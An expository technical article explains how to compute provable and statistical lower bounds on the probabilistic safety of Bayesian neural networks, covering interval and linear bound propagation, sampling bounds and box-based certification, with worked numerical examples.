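# Probabilistic Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and the Certification of Training

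## Neural networks with uncertain weights, and what it means to verify one

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, so this distribution also determines how probable a given behaviour is. Probabilistic safety is the probability that a network drawn at random from the distribution keeps its outputs inside a safe region for every input in some set. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) showed how to compute a provable lower bound on this probability. Later work used the same kind of computation for other purposes, including finding regions of weights in which a model can change without losing a required property, and bounding every model that a training run could produce.

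All of this draws on two older subjects, Bayesian inference for neural networks and the formal verification of networks with fixed weights.

### A distribution over weights

A neural network is a function f(x; w), where the input x might be the pixel values of an image. The vector w holds all the network's adjustable numbers, which include weights that multiply signals and biases that shift them. From here on, "weights" refers to both. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds the biases, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the results. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

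Ordinary training searches for a single good w. Bayesian training starts from a prior p(w), a distribution that expresses what one assumes about the weights before seeing data, often a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the labels in the training set D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

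A model with one weight, f(x; w) = wx, shows the effect. The prior on w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only observation is y = 2 at x = 1, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The posterior is then Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.5. Its mean is halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the value of 2 that would fit the observation exactly, and it is narrower than the prior.

To predict the output y for a new input x, a Bayesian network averages over the posterior:

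p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes this average as an ensemble of infinitely many networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. In the one-weight model, the prediction at x = 3 has mean 3. Uncertainty about w contributes a variance of 4.5 and the noise adds another 1, so the prediction is much less certain at x = 3 than near the model's one data point. When a single answer is needed, the usual rule is to pick the class with the highest average probability, or in regression the average output.

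Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a real network. The term p(D) is an integral over all the weights, of which there may be millions, and the network's non-linearity makes exact integration impossible. Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives two standard examples, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which the work on probabilistic safety also considers.

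Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and looks for the member q(w) closest to the posterior. Blundell and colleagues use a Gaussian with independent coordinates, so that each weight has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and no weight's value carries information about another's. This only doubles the number of quantities to learn. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and minimising it amounts to minimising

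KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − E_q[log p(D | w)]

The first term penalises distance between q and the prior, the second penalises a poor fit to the data, and p(D), which is hard to compute, no longer appears. Each training step draws a standard Gaussian noise vector ε, sets w = μ + σε coordinate by coordinate, runs the network with those weights, and adjusts μ and σ by gradient descent. After training, q is available as an explicit formula.

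Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, explains it with a frictionless puck sliding over a hilly surface. The puck's position is the weight vector, and the height of the surface is −log[p(w) p(D | w)], so probable weights lie in the valleys. Each iteration gives the puck a random momentum, simulates its slide for a set number of small steps, and then accepts or rejects its end point. The acceptance probability is min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), where H is the sum of potential and kinetic energy. Exact motion would conserve H, so every proposal would be accepted; the accept-or-reject step corrects for the error of simulating in finite steps. If the current weights follow the posterior, so do the next ones, and a chain started elsewhere will typically converge to it. But the convergence is only asymptotic,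 and any actual run produces a finite list of weight vectors.

Most applications use variational inference. *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters* (2025) attributes this to the number of dimensions in weight space and the posterior's many separate peaks, both of which make sampling hard. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes variational inference as giving up statistical fidelity for scale. The amount of fidelity lost matters a good deal for any guarantee stated in terms of q, and the notation can hide this issue. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) write p(w | D) for whichever approximation they use, so their proofs concern the approximate posterior, not the exact one.

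### Verifying a network with fixed weights

Now take a single w and hold it fixed. One cannot prove that an image classifier recognises cats correctly, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat to prove it against. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, makes this point and concludes that verification has to settle for narrower properties that do have a definition. The usual form is a specification (T, S), which demands that the network map every input in the set T to an output in the set S. Linear constraints describe S:

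S = { y : Cy + d ≥ 0 }

where C is a matrix, d is a vector, and each row states one inequality. Wicker and colleagues in 2020 used a regression network that had learned y = x³ from noisy data, with T = [−0.2, 0.2] and S = [−5, 5]. Written as constraints, that S is y + 5 ≥ 0 and −y + 5 ≥ 0.

The standard application is to adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer. Here T is a box around a test image in which each pixel changes by at most ε, and S requires the true class to score at least as high as every other class. With ε = 2/255, a typical choice for colour photographs, each pixel can change by up to two of its 256 brightness levels.

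Proof is needed because an attack can miss a perturbation that changes the network's prediction. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A strong gradient-based attack on a small digit classifier, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, failed to stop the network from classifying an image as an eight. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same permitted size that made the network classify the image as a two.

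Exhaustive search is slow because of the ReLUs. Each one is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can quickly decide whether any input in T with that pattern of states breaks a given constraint of S. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, and therefore up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns. This was feasible because the solver could ignore most of the ReLUs most of the time.

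Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, so an algorithm that was fast even in the worst case would yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems widely believed to be hard. Katz and colleagues stated this result, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The original argument for membership in NP was to guess a violating input and check it, but it set no limit on how many digits the input's real numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active and use the linear program to find the input. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

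A verifier is sound if every verdict it returns is correct, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Complete methods may have to work through an exponential number of cases. Incomplete methods are faster but leave some questions undecided, so a specification they fail to prove may still be true. A lower bound is also called sound if it is guaranteed to lie at or below the true value, even if it is far below.

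### Carrying an interval through a network

The sound method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP). It assigns each input coordinate an interval, then computes, layer by layer, an interval guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. For a weighted sum with weight matrix W and bias b, if the incoming intervals have midpoints m and radii r, the outgoing intervals have midpoints Wm + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. Because a ReLU never decreases, applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the output interval.

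Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(2x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x + 1), y = h₁ − h₂

and let x range over T = [−1, 1].

| Quantity | Interval from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 1 | [−1, 3] | [−1, 3] |
| x + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| h₁ | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| h₂ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y | [−2, 3] | [−0.5, 1] |

The result is sound because the true range lies inside the computed one, so IBP proves the specification y ≤ 4. It cannot prove y ≤ 2, although that is true, and it gives the same inconclusive result for y ≤ 0.5, which is false.

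Every interval in the table is exact except the one in the last row. Its upper end of 3 would need both h₁ = 3, which happens only at x = 1, and h₂ = 0, which happens only at x = −1. Albarghouthi names this as the main weakness of intervals, which bound each neuron separately without capturing how the neurons' values vary together. In his simplest example, a network adds x to −x, so its output is always zero, but for x in [0, 1] intervals give [−1, 1].

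One of two common remedies is to split T and treat the pieces separately. On [−1, 0] the same arithmetic gives y in [−1, 1], and on [0, 1] it gives [−1, 2], so y ≤ 2 on all of T. Splitting repeatedly, over inputs or over the states of ReLUs, is called branch and bound, and many complete tools work this way.

The other remedy is linear bound propagation (LBP), which encloses each neuron between two linear functions instead of two numbers. For a ReLU whose input z runs from −1 to 3, one valid pair of lines is 0.75z below and 0.75z + 0.75 above. Since z = 2x + 1 and h₂ = x + 1 throughout T, y lies between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.5. Over T, these bounds give the range [−0.75, 1], whose upper end is exact. The bounds improve because x stays in the formula, so the two hidden neurons can partly cancel. LBP takes more computation than IBP, which takes only about as much work as running the network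 twice.

IBP is more useful than this example suggests because it takes little computation. Gowal and colleagues found its bounds loose on ordinary networks but fairly tight on networks trained to keep them small. Such training is called certified training, which is different from proving something about the training procedure itself. They measured success by the share of test images for which a separate, more exact verifier could not rule out a misclassification. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, they cut the best previous figure from 19.32% to 8.05%. On the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set, with ε = 8/255, they cut it from 78.22% to 67.96%, which is still high. Interval arithmetic also works when the weights are intervals, and the Bayesian methods use this to put intervals on the weights as well as on the inputs.

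Verification of fixed-weight networks has improved greatly since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main-track winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines LBP with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The benchmarks included an image classifier with 138 million weights. But for six much smaller classifiers, all produced by certified training, the same tool failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each.

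The networks in the competition's traffic-sign benchmark are labelled "BNN", which is also the usual abbreviation for a Bayesian neural network. In the benchmark it stands for binary (or binarized) neural network, a kind that saves memory and energy by restricting weights, activations or both to +1 and −1. Such a network still has one fixed weight vector, and an ordinary verifier can check it. The weights of a Bayesian neural network instead follow a distribution, and some weight vectors may satisfy a specification that others violate.

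## Probabilistic safety and the set of safe weights

In symbols, Wicker and colleagues in 2020 defined the probabilistic safety of a Bayesian network for a specification (T, S) as

P_safe(T, S) = Prob( f(x; w) ∈ S for every x in T ), with w drawn from q

Only the weights are random. The inputs have no distribution, so a network that breaks the specification at a single point of T counts as unsafe, however rare that input may be in practice. If P_safe is 0.9, a network drawn from q has a 90% chance of mapping every input in T to an output in S.

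### From functions to volumes

The condition in this definition concerns a function's behaviour at infinitely many inputs. It is also a condition on where w lies. Wicker and colleagues collect all the weight vectors that meet it into one set, the maximal safe set:

H = { w : f(x; w) ∈ S for every x in T }

Probabilistic safety is the probability of this set:

P_safe(T, S) = ∫_H q(w) dw

A drawn w satisfies the specification exactly when it lies in H, so the two events have the same probability. For this probability to be defined, H must be measurable. For a fixed x, the weights with f(x; w) in S form a closed set, because f is continuous in w and S is closed. H is the intersection of these sets over all x in T, so it is also closed and therefore measurable.

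This identity turns a question about functions into one about volume in weight space, with each region measured by its probability under q. It also separates H from q, which the definition of P_safe mixes together. H depends on the architecture and the specification but not on the training data, so retraining the network on new data changes only q.

The identity is useful because no part of H can have more probability than the whole. If every network in a region of weights is proved safe, the region's probability is a lower bound on P_safe, even if the rest of H remains unknown. In practice these regions are boxes. Similarly, if every network in a region is proved unsafe, 1 minus the region's probability is an upper bound on P_safe. Wicker and colleagues added this upper bound in 2023.

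### A safe set small enough to draw

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, illustrate the safe set with a network that has only two weights:

f(x; w) = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x))

T contains only the input x = 1, the output is safe if it is at most 1, and the two weights are independent standard normal variables. The network is small enough that one can calculate P_safe exactly.

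If w₁ is zero or negative, the inner ReLU returns 0 and so does the network. If w₂ is zero or negative, the outer ReLU returns 0. All these networks are safe. When both weights are positive, the output is w₁w₂, and the network is unsafe exactly when this product exceeds 1. For a given positive value a of w₁, that happens when w₂ is greater than 1/a. At a = 0.5 the second weight has to exceed 2, which has a probability of about 2%, while at a = 2 it only has to exceed 0.5, which has a probability of about 31%. Averaging over all positive a gives

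1 − P_safe = ∫₀^∞ φ(a) [1 − Φ(1/a)] da ≈ 0.052

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. P_safe is therefore about 0.948.

With w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis, the safe set H is the whole plane except the region above the curve w₂ = 1/w₁ in the upper right quadrant. The curve falls steeply near the vertical axis, passes through (1, 1) and flattens out above the horizontal axis. Points on the curve are safe. The three quadrants that are entirely safe contribute 0.75 to P_safe, and the region on or below the curve in the upper right quadrant contributes the other 0.198.

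Even this safe set is not convex. The weight vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both safe, with an output of 0, but the point halfway between them, (1.5, 1.5), gives 2.25, which is unsafe. H can also be disconnected. If one removes both ReLUs and requires the output to be at least 1, the safe weights satisfy w₁w₂ ≥ 1, so they form two separate regions, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Wicker and colleagues noted in 2020 that H is generally not connected, which is why they assembled their safe regions from pieces.

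When the weights vary as well as the input, fixing the state of every ReLU no longer makes the network linear. The weights of successive layers multiply each other, so the output is a polynomial, and the set of safe weights can have a curved edge. Batten and colleagues give this polynomial form as the reason exact methods based on mixed-integer linear programming do not carry over directly to Bayesian networks.

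Batten and colleagues conclude that computing P_safe exactly is infeasible even for moderately sized networks. Checking whether a single weight vector belongs to H means verifying a network with fixed weights, which is already NP-complete, and the integral above requires this check for a continuum of weight vectors in thousands or millions of dimensions.

### Safe at each input, or safe at all of them

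P_safe is easy to confuse with a weaker quantity. Pointwise safety takes one input at a time, asks how probable it is that a random network handles that input safely, and reports the worst case:

min over x in T of Prob( f(x; w) ∈ S )

P_safe is never larger than this. Let H_x be the set of weights that are safe at the input x. A network that is safe on all of T is safe at x, so H lies inside H_x and cannot have more probability. Since this holds for every x in T, it holds for the x where H_x has the least probability. (Wicker and colleagues prove the same inequality in an appendix to the 2020 paper. The printed proof has "in S" where it needs "not in S", but the result is correct.)

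Pointwise safety can exceed P_safe by almost 1. Suppose that T is a circle of length 1 and that each network fails on an interval of length 0.01, whose position is uniformly random. Any given input lies in the failing interval with probability 0.01, so pointwise safety is 0.99. But every network fails somewhere on the circle, so P_safe is 0. If T is instead an arc of the circle with length t ≤ 0.99, a network is unsafe when its failing interval overlaps the arc, so P_safe is 0.99 − t, which is 0.89 for t = 0.1.

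The gap arises because different networks fail at different inputs. If 1% of the networks failed everywhere and the rest nowhere, both quantities would be 0.99. They also agree in the two-weight example if T grows from the single point 1 to the interval [0, 1]. The output never decreases as x increases, so any network that is unsafe somewhere on the interval is unsafe at x = 1, and both quantities stay at 0.948.

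Whether P_safe or pointwise safety matters depends on how people use the network. If a company draws one set of weights and installs it in a product, an attacker can study that copy and look for an input on which it fails. P_safe is the probability that no such input exists in T. If the company instead draws new weights for every query, and the attacker has to choose the input before the draw, the attacker's chance of success is at most 1 minus the pointwise safety. A Bayesian network that averages its predictions could be right everywhere even when P_safe is 0, as in the circle example, where 99% of the networks are right at each input.

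Wicker and colleagues also state that if S requires some output to exceed a positive number a, then a · P_safe is at most the smallest average value of that output over T. This is guaranteed only if the output is never negative, as is true of a class probability, but they leave out this condition. For example, suppose that a = 1, half the networks always output 2, and the other half always output −100. Then a · P_safe is 0.5, but the average output is −49.

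### Estimating the probability by sampling

One can estimate P_safe without finding any region of safe weights. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, start from the fact that a weight vector drawn from q defines an ordinary network, which an ordinary verifier can check. Each draw is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "safe" with probability P_safe. After n independent draws, the fraction p̂ of safe networks is the estimate. (They actually estimate the probability that some input in T changes the prediction too much, which is the same idea counted from the unsafe side.)

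Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a fraction is likely to be from the true probability:

Prob( |p̂ − P_safe| > θ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nθ²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for n shows that n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2θ²) draws are enough for an error of at most θ with confidence 1 − δ. Cardelli and colleagues use this formula and call it the Chernoff bound. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the formula gives 18,445 networks.

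| Error θ | Draws at δ = 0.05 | Draws at δ = 0.01 | Draws at δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 265 | 1,071 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 | 107,083 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 | 10,708,207 |

The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a larger network needs no more draws, although it takes longer to verify. Raising the confidence by reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a billion takes less than six times as many draws, while making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

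Fewer draws are enough when P_safe is close to 0 or 1. If P_safe were below 0.99, the chance of drawing 299 safe networks in a row would be less than 5%, so 299 successes and no failures establish P_safe ≥ 0.99 with 95% confidence. Cardelli and colleagues take advantage of this with a sequential method, which recalculates the required number of draws after each one and stops as soon as it has enough. They set both θ and δ to 0.075, for which the formula above requires 292 draws. The sequential method needed at most 181 once it had established that the probability was at least 0.9. Each image took 120 seconds on average for at most 292 draws, so 18,445 draws at the same speed would take more than two hours.

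The accuracy of the estimate depends on how each network is checked. For a small network that distinguished ones from sevens, Cardelli and colleagues used a verifier that computes the range of the outputs. Because it scaled poorly, they let only a selected part of each image vary. They used gradient-based attacks instead for all ten digits and for a traffic-sign network with over four million weights. An attack can miss an unsafe input, so the fraction of networks that survive it estimates an upper bound on P_safe. A sound but incomplete verifier gives an estimate of a lower bound, which is safer, if every undecided network is counted as unsafe.

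Their results also show that the estimated robustness depends heavily on q. They compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference with Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that needs less computation and switches parts of the network off at random. The three methods had similar accuracy on the ones and sevens. But as the specification became stricter, the estimated robustness of the dropout network dropped abruptly from 1 to 0, while for the other two it fell gradually.

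### Is a confidence level good enough?

Wicker, Laurenti, Patane and Kwiatkowska have argued both sides of this question. In 2019 they proposed the sampling method with others, and presented it as an important step towards using neural networks in safety-critical applications. In 2020 the four wrote that statistical methods cannot in practice give the certified guarantees that such applications need. In 2023 they added that a bound which holds only with probability 1 − δ "may not be sufficient in safety-critical contexts", which need worst-case guarantees over everything the network might do. The bounds in their later work hold with certainty for the given q.

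In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) argue for sampling. They use the formula above to estimate the probability that a Bayesian controller keeps a simulated car safe throughout a driving scenario. This probability differs from P_safe because the simulated drives are random too, but the statistics are the same. They argue that such an estimate can help to certify a controller, that one can make the error and δ as small as one likes, and that engineers already use similar measures to certify models of computer-controlled physical systems. The formula also fixes the number of simulations in advance, so they can all run in parallel.

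The objection to δ looks weak on its own, because P_safe is already a probability. Suppose an engineer draws a network from q and installs it only if sampling has given a lower bound on P_safe of at least 0.99, with δ = 10⁻⁹. The chance of installing an unsafe network is then at most 0.01 + 10⁻⁹. A bound of 0.99 that holds with certainty would remove only the 10⁻⁹. The δs add up over many specifications. With δ = 0.05 for each of 10,000 images, an average of up to 500 estimates could be off by more than θ. But 95% confidence in all 10,000 at once requires 64,497 draws per image instead of 18,445, which is much more computation but still feasible.

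Sampling is less practical for very small failure probabilities. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli note that life-critical systems have traditionally had to show failure probabilities of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. They calculate that if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, 10,000 copies would have to run for an average of 114 years before one failed. Similarly, showing with 95% confidence that 1 − P_safe is below 10⁻⁹ would require about three billion sampled networks, all of them safe.

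The comparison is not exact, since a computer can check many networks at once and does not have to wait for a real flight to end. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible for a system that rarely receives inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. Bounds that hold with certainty do not automatically do better. The highest such bounds that Wicker and colleagues reported in 2020 for an aircraft collision-avoidance network were 0.9999, so up to one network in 10,000 could still be unsafe.

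A similar debate took place in probabilistic model checking, which computes how likely a random system is to behave in a given way. In 2004 Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*, compared numerical methods with sampling on models such as queues and computer clusters. Sampling worked on far larger systems and quickly gave answers with some uncertainty, but reducing that uncertainty took much more computation. With numerical methods, extra accuracy took almost no more computation. They suggested sampling for early prototypes and numerical methods for problems that need very high accuracy. That advice applies only partly to Bayesian neural networks, because no known method improves accuracy for them with so little extra computation.

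Whether the guarantee is certain or statistical also depends on the form of q. For a Gaussian with independent coordinates, the probability of a box has an exact formula. For other continuous distributions, Wicker and colleagues wrote in 2020, it must be estimated by sampling, which reintroduces statistical error. In 2023 they treated the list of weight vectors sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the whole distribution, so that each box shrinks to a single point. The resulting bound is certain for the networks on the list, but it does not show how well the list represents the posterior.

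Kwiatkowska returned to sampling in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024), written with Zhang, Wang and colleagues. They argue that methods based on bound propagation can be too conservative, and report tighter bounds in less time on complex tasks. They bound the average over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 25%, with a stated confidence. But they sample the inputs as well as the weights, so they no longer require a network to be safe for every x in T. Cardelli and colleagues had warned in 2019 against putting a distribution on the inputs in safety-critical work, because adversarial examples often occupy a negligible part of the input space and random inputs will rarely hit them.

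Sampling only the weights avoids that problem, but it still produces isolated points. Under a Gaussian q, any finite set of weight vectors has probability zero, even if a verifier has proved them all safe. A lower bound that holds with certainty therefore requires whole regions of safe weights.

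## Proving a box of weights safe and adding up its probability

In 2020 Wicker and colleagues published an algorithm that finds such regions and measures them. Its regions are boxes, with one interval per weight. Other shapes could fit the safe set H more closely, but boxes have two practical advantages. Interval arithmetic can carry a box through a network, and if q is a Gaussian with independent coordinates, the probability of a box is a simple product. The algorithm needs a specification (T, S), the distribution q, a number of draws N, and a number γ that sets the size of the boxes. It has five steps:

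1. Draw a weight vector w′ from q.
2. Build a box around w′ by extending each coordinate in both directions. The extension is γ times a measure of that weight's spread under q.
3. Compute an enclosure, a set certain to contain f(x; w) for every x in T and every w in the box.
4. Keep the box if the enclosure lies inside S, and otherwise discard it.
5. After N draws, make sure that the kept boxes do not overlap, and add up their probabilities.

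Every kept box lies inside H, and the probabilities of disjoint sets add up, so the total cannot exceed P_safe.

The algorithm draws weights at random, but its lower bound holds without a confidence level because the draws only determine which boxes to check. A box that passes step 4 is safe however it was chosen, and Wicker and colleagues note that the bound holds for any way of choosing boxes. Two runs will usually give different lower bounds, both valid. Drawing from q is sensible because a box of a given size adds more probability to the bound where q is concentrated.

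A wider box contains more probability, but it is also more likely to contain an unsafe weight vector or to give an enclosure too loose to fit inside S. As printed in 2020, the algorithm extends each coordinate by γ times the weight's variance. Wicker and colleagues state the margins of their 2023 experiments in standard deviations, and Batten and colleagues describe the 2020 boxes the same way. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose between the two, and the bound is sound either way. For a weight with a standard deviation of 0.1, γ = 2 extends the box by 0.02 on each side if it multiplies the variance, and by 0.2 if it multiplies the standard deviation.

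The network from the previous section, ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)), illustrates the algorithm. As before, x = 1, the output is safe if it is at most 1, and both weights are standard normal. With γ = 1, a first draw of (0, 0) gives the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The hidden neuron lies in [0, 1], its product with w₂ lies in [−1, 1], and the output lies in [0, 1], so the algorithm keeps the box. If the next draw is (0.8, 0.6), the box is [−0.2, 1.8] × [−0.4, 1.6] and the output can reach 1.8 × 1.6 = 2.88. The algorithm discards this box, even though the drawn network itself has a safe output of 0.48.

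### Enclosing every output of a box

Step 3 is the difficult one. A neuron computes ζ = Σ Wⱼzⱼ + b, where the zⱼ are the values from the previous layer. When the weights are fixed, this is a linear function of the zⱼ. When the weights vary too, each term Wⱼzⱼ is a product of two unknowns and is therefore bilinear, meaning linear in either factor when the other is fixed.

Bilinearity makes the range of a single product easy to find. Suppose that W lies in [Wᴸ, Wᵁ] and z in [zᴸ, zᵁ]. For any fixed W, the product is linear in z, so it is smallest at one end of z's interval and largest at the other. With z fixed at an end, the same holds for W. The extremes therefore occur at corners of the rectangle of possible pairs, and IBP only has to compare four numbers to find the interval for the product:

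[ min(Wᴸzᴸ, Wᴸzᵁ, Wᵁzᴸ, Wᵁzᵁ), max(Wᴸzᴸ, Wᴸzᵁ, Wᵁzᴸ, Wᵁzᵁ) ]

IBP adds up these intervals, adds the interval for the bias, and applies the ReLU to both ends. Here is one neuron with two incoming values:

| Term | Weight or bias | Incoming value | Corner products | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁z₁ | [−1, 2] | [1, 3] | −1, −3, 2, 6 | [−3, 6] |
| W₂z₂ | [0.5, 1] | [0, 2] | 0, 1, 0, 2 | [0, 2] |
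| b | [−0.5, 0.5] | – | – | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Sum | | | | [−3.5, 8.5] |
| After the ReLU | | | | [0, 8.5] |

If the weights and the bias were fixed at the midpoints of their intervals, the sum would lie in [0.5, 3]. Letting them vary makes the interval almost five times as wide, and the next layer starts from that wider interval.

The result is exact for this one neuron because each weight and each incoming value appears only once, and all of them can take their worst values at the same time. IBP loses precision over several layers because it treats neurons in the same layer as if they varied independently, when they depend on the same input and the same earlier weights.

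Some of the loss can be avoided in the last layer. Suppose a classifier has one hidden neuron with a value h in [1, 4], and its two class scores are v₁h and v₂h, with v₁ in [2, 2.5] and v₂ in [1, 1.5]. The first class always scores higher, because v₁ is always larger than v₂. But the separate intervals for the scores are [2, 10] and [1, 6], which overlap, so they don't prove this. Wicker and colleagues therefore propagate intervals only up to the last hidden layer, then combine the constraint with the final weights. In the example, v₁ − v₂ lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the difference between the scores, (v₁ − v₂)h, lies in [0.5, 6] and is always positive.

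### Linear bounds on a product

LBP needs a linear function below each product and another above it. Wicker and colleagues take these from McCormick's inequalities, a standard tool in optimisation. Since W − Wᴸ and z − zᴸ are never negative, neither is their product. Multiplying out (W − Wᴸ)(z − zᴸ) ≥ 0 gives the lower bound, and (Wᵁ − W)(z − zᴸ) ≥ 0 gives the upper one:

Wz ≥ Wᴸz + Wzᴸ − Wᴸzᴸ

Wz ≤ Wᵁz + Wzᴸ − Wᵁzᴸ

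The superscripted quantities are constants, so both right-hand sides are linear in W and z. For the first term in the table, they give

−z₁ + W₁ + 1 ≤ W₁z₁ ≤ 2z₁ + W₁ − 2

Over the whole rectangle, the lower function is never below −3 and the upper one never above 6, so for this product alone LBP gains nothing over the four corners. The benefit comes when later layers combine several neurons. Take x in [1, 2] and two hidden neurons, ax and bx, with a and b both in [0.9, 1.1]. Both neurons are always positive, so their ReLUs change nothing. Let the output be y = ax − bx. IBP puts each neuron in [0.9, 2.2] and y in [−1.3, 1.3]. McCormick's inequalities give

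ax ≤ 1.1x + a − 1.1 and bx ≥ 0.9x + b − 0.9

and subtracting them gives y ≤ 0.2x + a − b − 0.2. The largest value of this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. By symmetry y is at least −0.4, and [−0.4, 0.4] is the exact range.

In a deeper network, LBP also encloses each ReLU between two lines and substitutes these bounds layer by layer, which gives a pair of linear functions of the input and all the weights. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find because it occurs where each variable with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its interval and each variable with a negative coefficient is at the upper end.

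Linear bounds are sometimes looser than interval bounds. With W in [−1, 3] and z in [−2, 1], the smallest corner product is −6, but the lower function −z − 2W − 2 falls to −9. This can happen with the network's inputs, but not with ReLU outputs, which are never negative. Since both methods are sound, a program can compute both intervals and keep their intersection.

The computation IBP needs for one box grows in proportion to the number of hidden layers times the size of the largest weight matrix. For LBP, it grows with the square of the number of layers. Step 3 would also work with any other sound enclosure. For example, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) proposes two for networks whose inputs, weights and biases are all uncertain within known limits.

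### Why exact encodings do not carry over directly

When the weights are fixed, a mixed-integer linear program can decide exactly whether a network meets a specification. Such a program optimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if it is active and 0 if not, and everything else is linear because the weights are constants. Batten and colleagues identified the obstacle to treating the weights as variables, which is that the constraints then contain products of unknowns.

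For a box, however, there is a way round it. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, studied networks with interval weights for a different purpose. They merged neurons of an ordinary network to make it smaller, and used intervals to cover all the behaviour of the original. They then encoded the smaller network as a mixed-integer linear program by putting the ends of each interval in place of the weight variable. This works because the output of a ReLU is never negative. If every zⱼ is at least 0, then

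Σ Wⱼᴸzⱼ + bᴸ ≤ ζ ≤ Σ Wⱼᵁzⱼ + bᵁ

and the neuron can take every value between these limits. The ends of the intervals are constants, so the constraints are linear again. If the inputs are also non-negative, as pixel values usually are, the encoding is exact for a fully connected network. In a convolutional network the same weight multiplies several values, and the encoding would let it differ from one use to the next, so the answer would be sound but possibly loose.

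An exact solver could therefore replace IBP or LBP in step 3, though it would need much more computation per box. It would still only determine whether a given box is safe. It would not find the boxes or integrate q over H.

### The probability of a box

Suppose that q is a Gaussian with independent coordinates, and that weight j has mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ. The probability of a box with intervals [lⱼ, uⱼ] is then the product of the probabilities of its intervals:

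P(box) = ∏ⱼ ½ [ erf((uⱼ − μⱼ) / (σⱼ√2)) − erf((lⱼ − μⱼ) / (σⱼ√2)) ]

Here erf is the error function, which standard software computes accurately. Each factor equals Φ((uⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ) − Φ((lⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ). For instance, a weight with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1 lies in [0.1, 0.4] with probability Φ(2) − Φ(−1), or about 0.819. Each factor is below 1 when its interval is finite, so the product shrinks as the number of weights grows.

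For the two-weight network, one can choose the boxes by hand and compare the total with the exact P_safe of about 0.948:

| Safe region added | Total probability |
|---|---|
| w₁ ≤ 0, with any w₂ | 0.500 |
| w₁ > 0 and w₂ ≤ 0 | 0.750 |
| (0, 1] × (0, 1] | 0.867 |
| (0, 0.5] × (1, 2] and its mirror image (1, 2] × (0, 0.5] | 0.919 |

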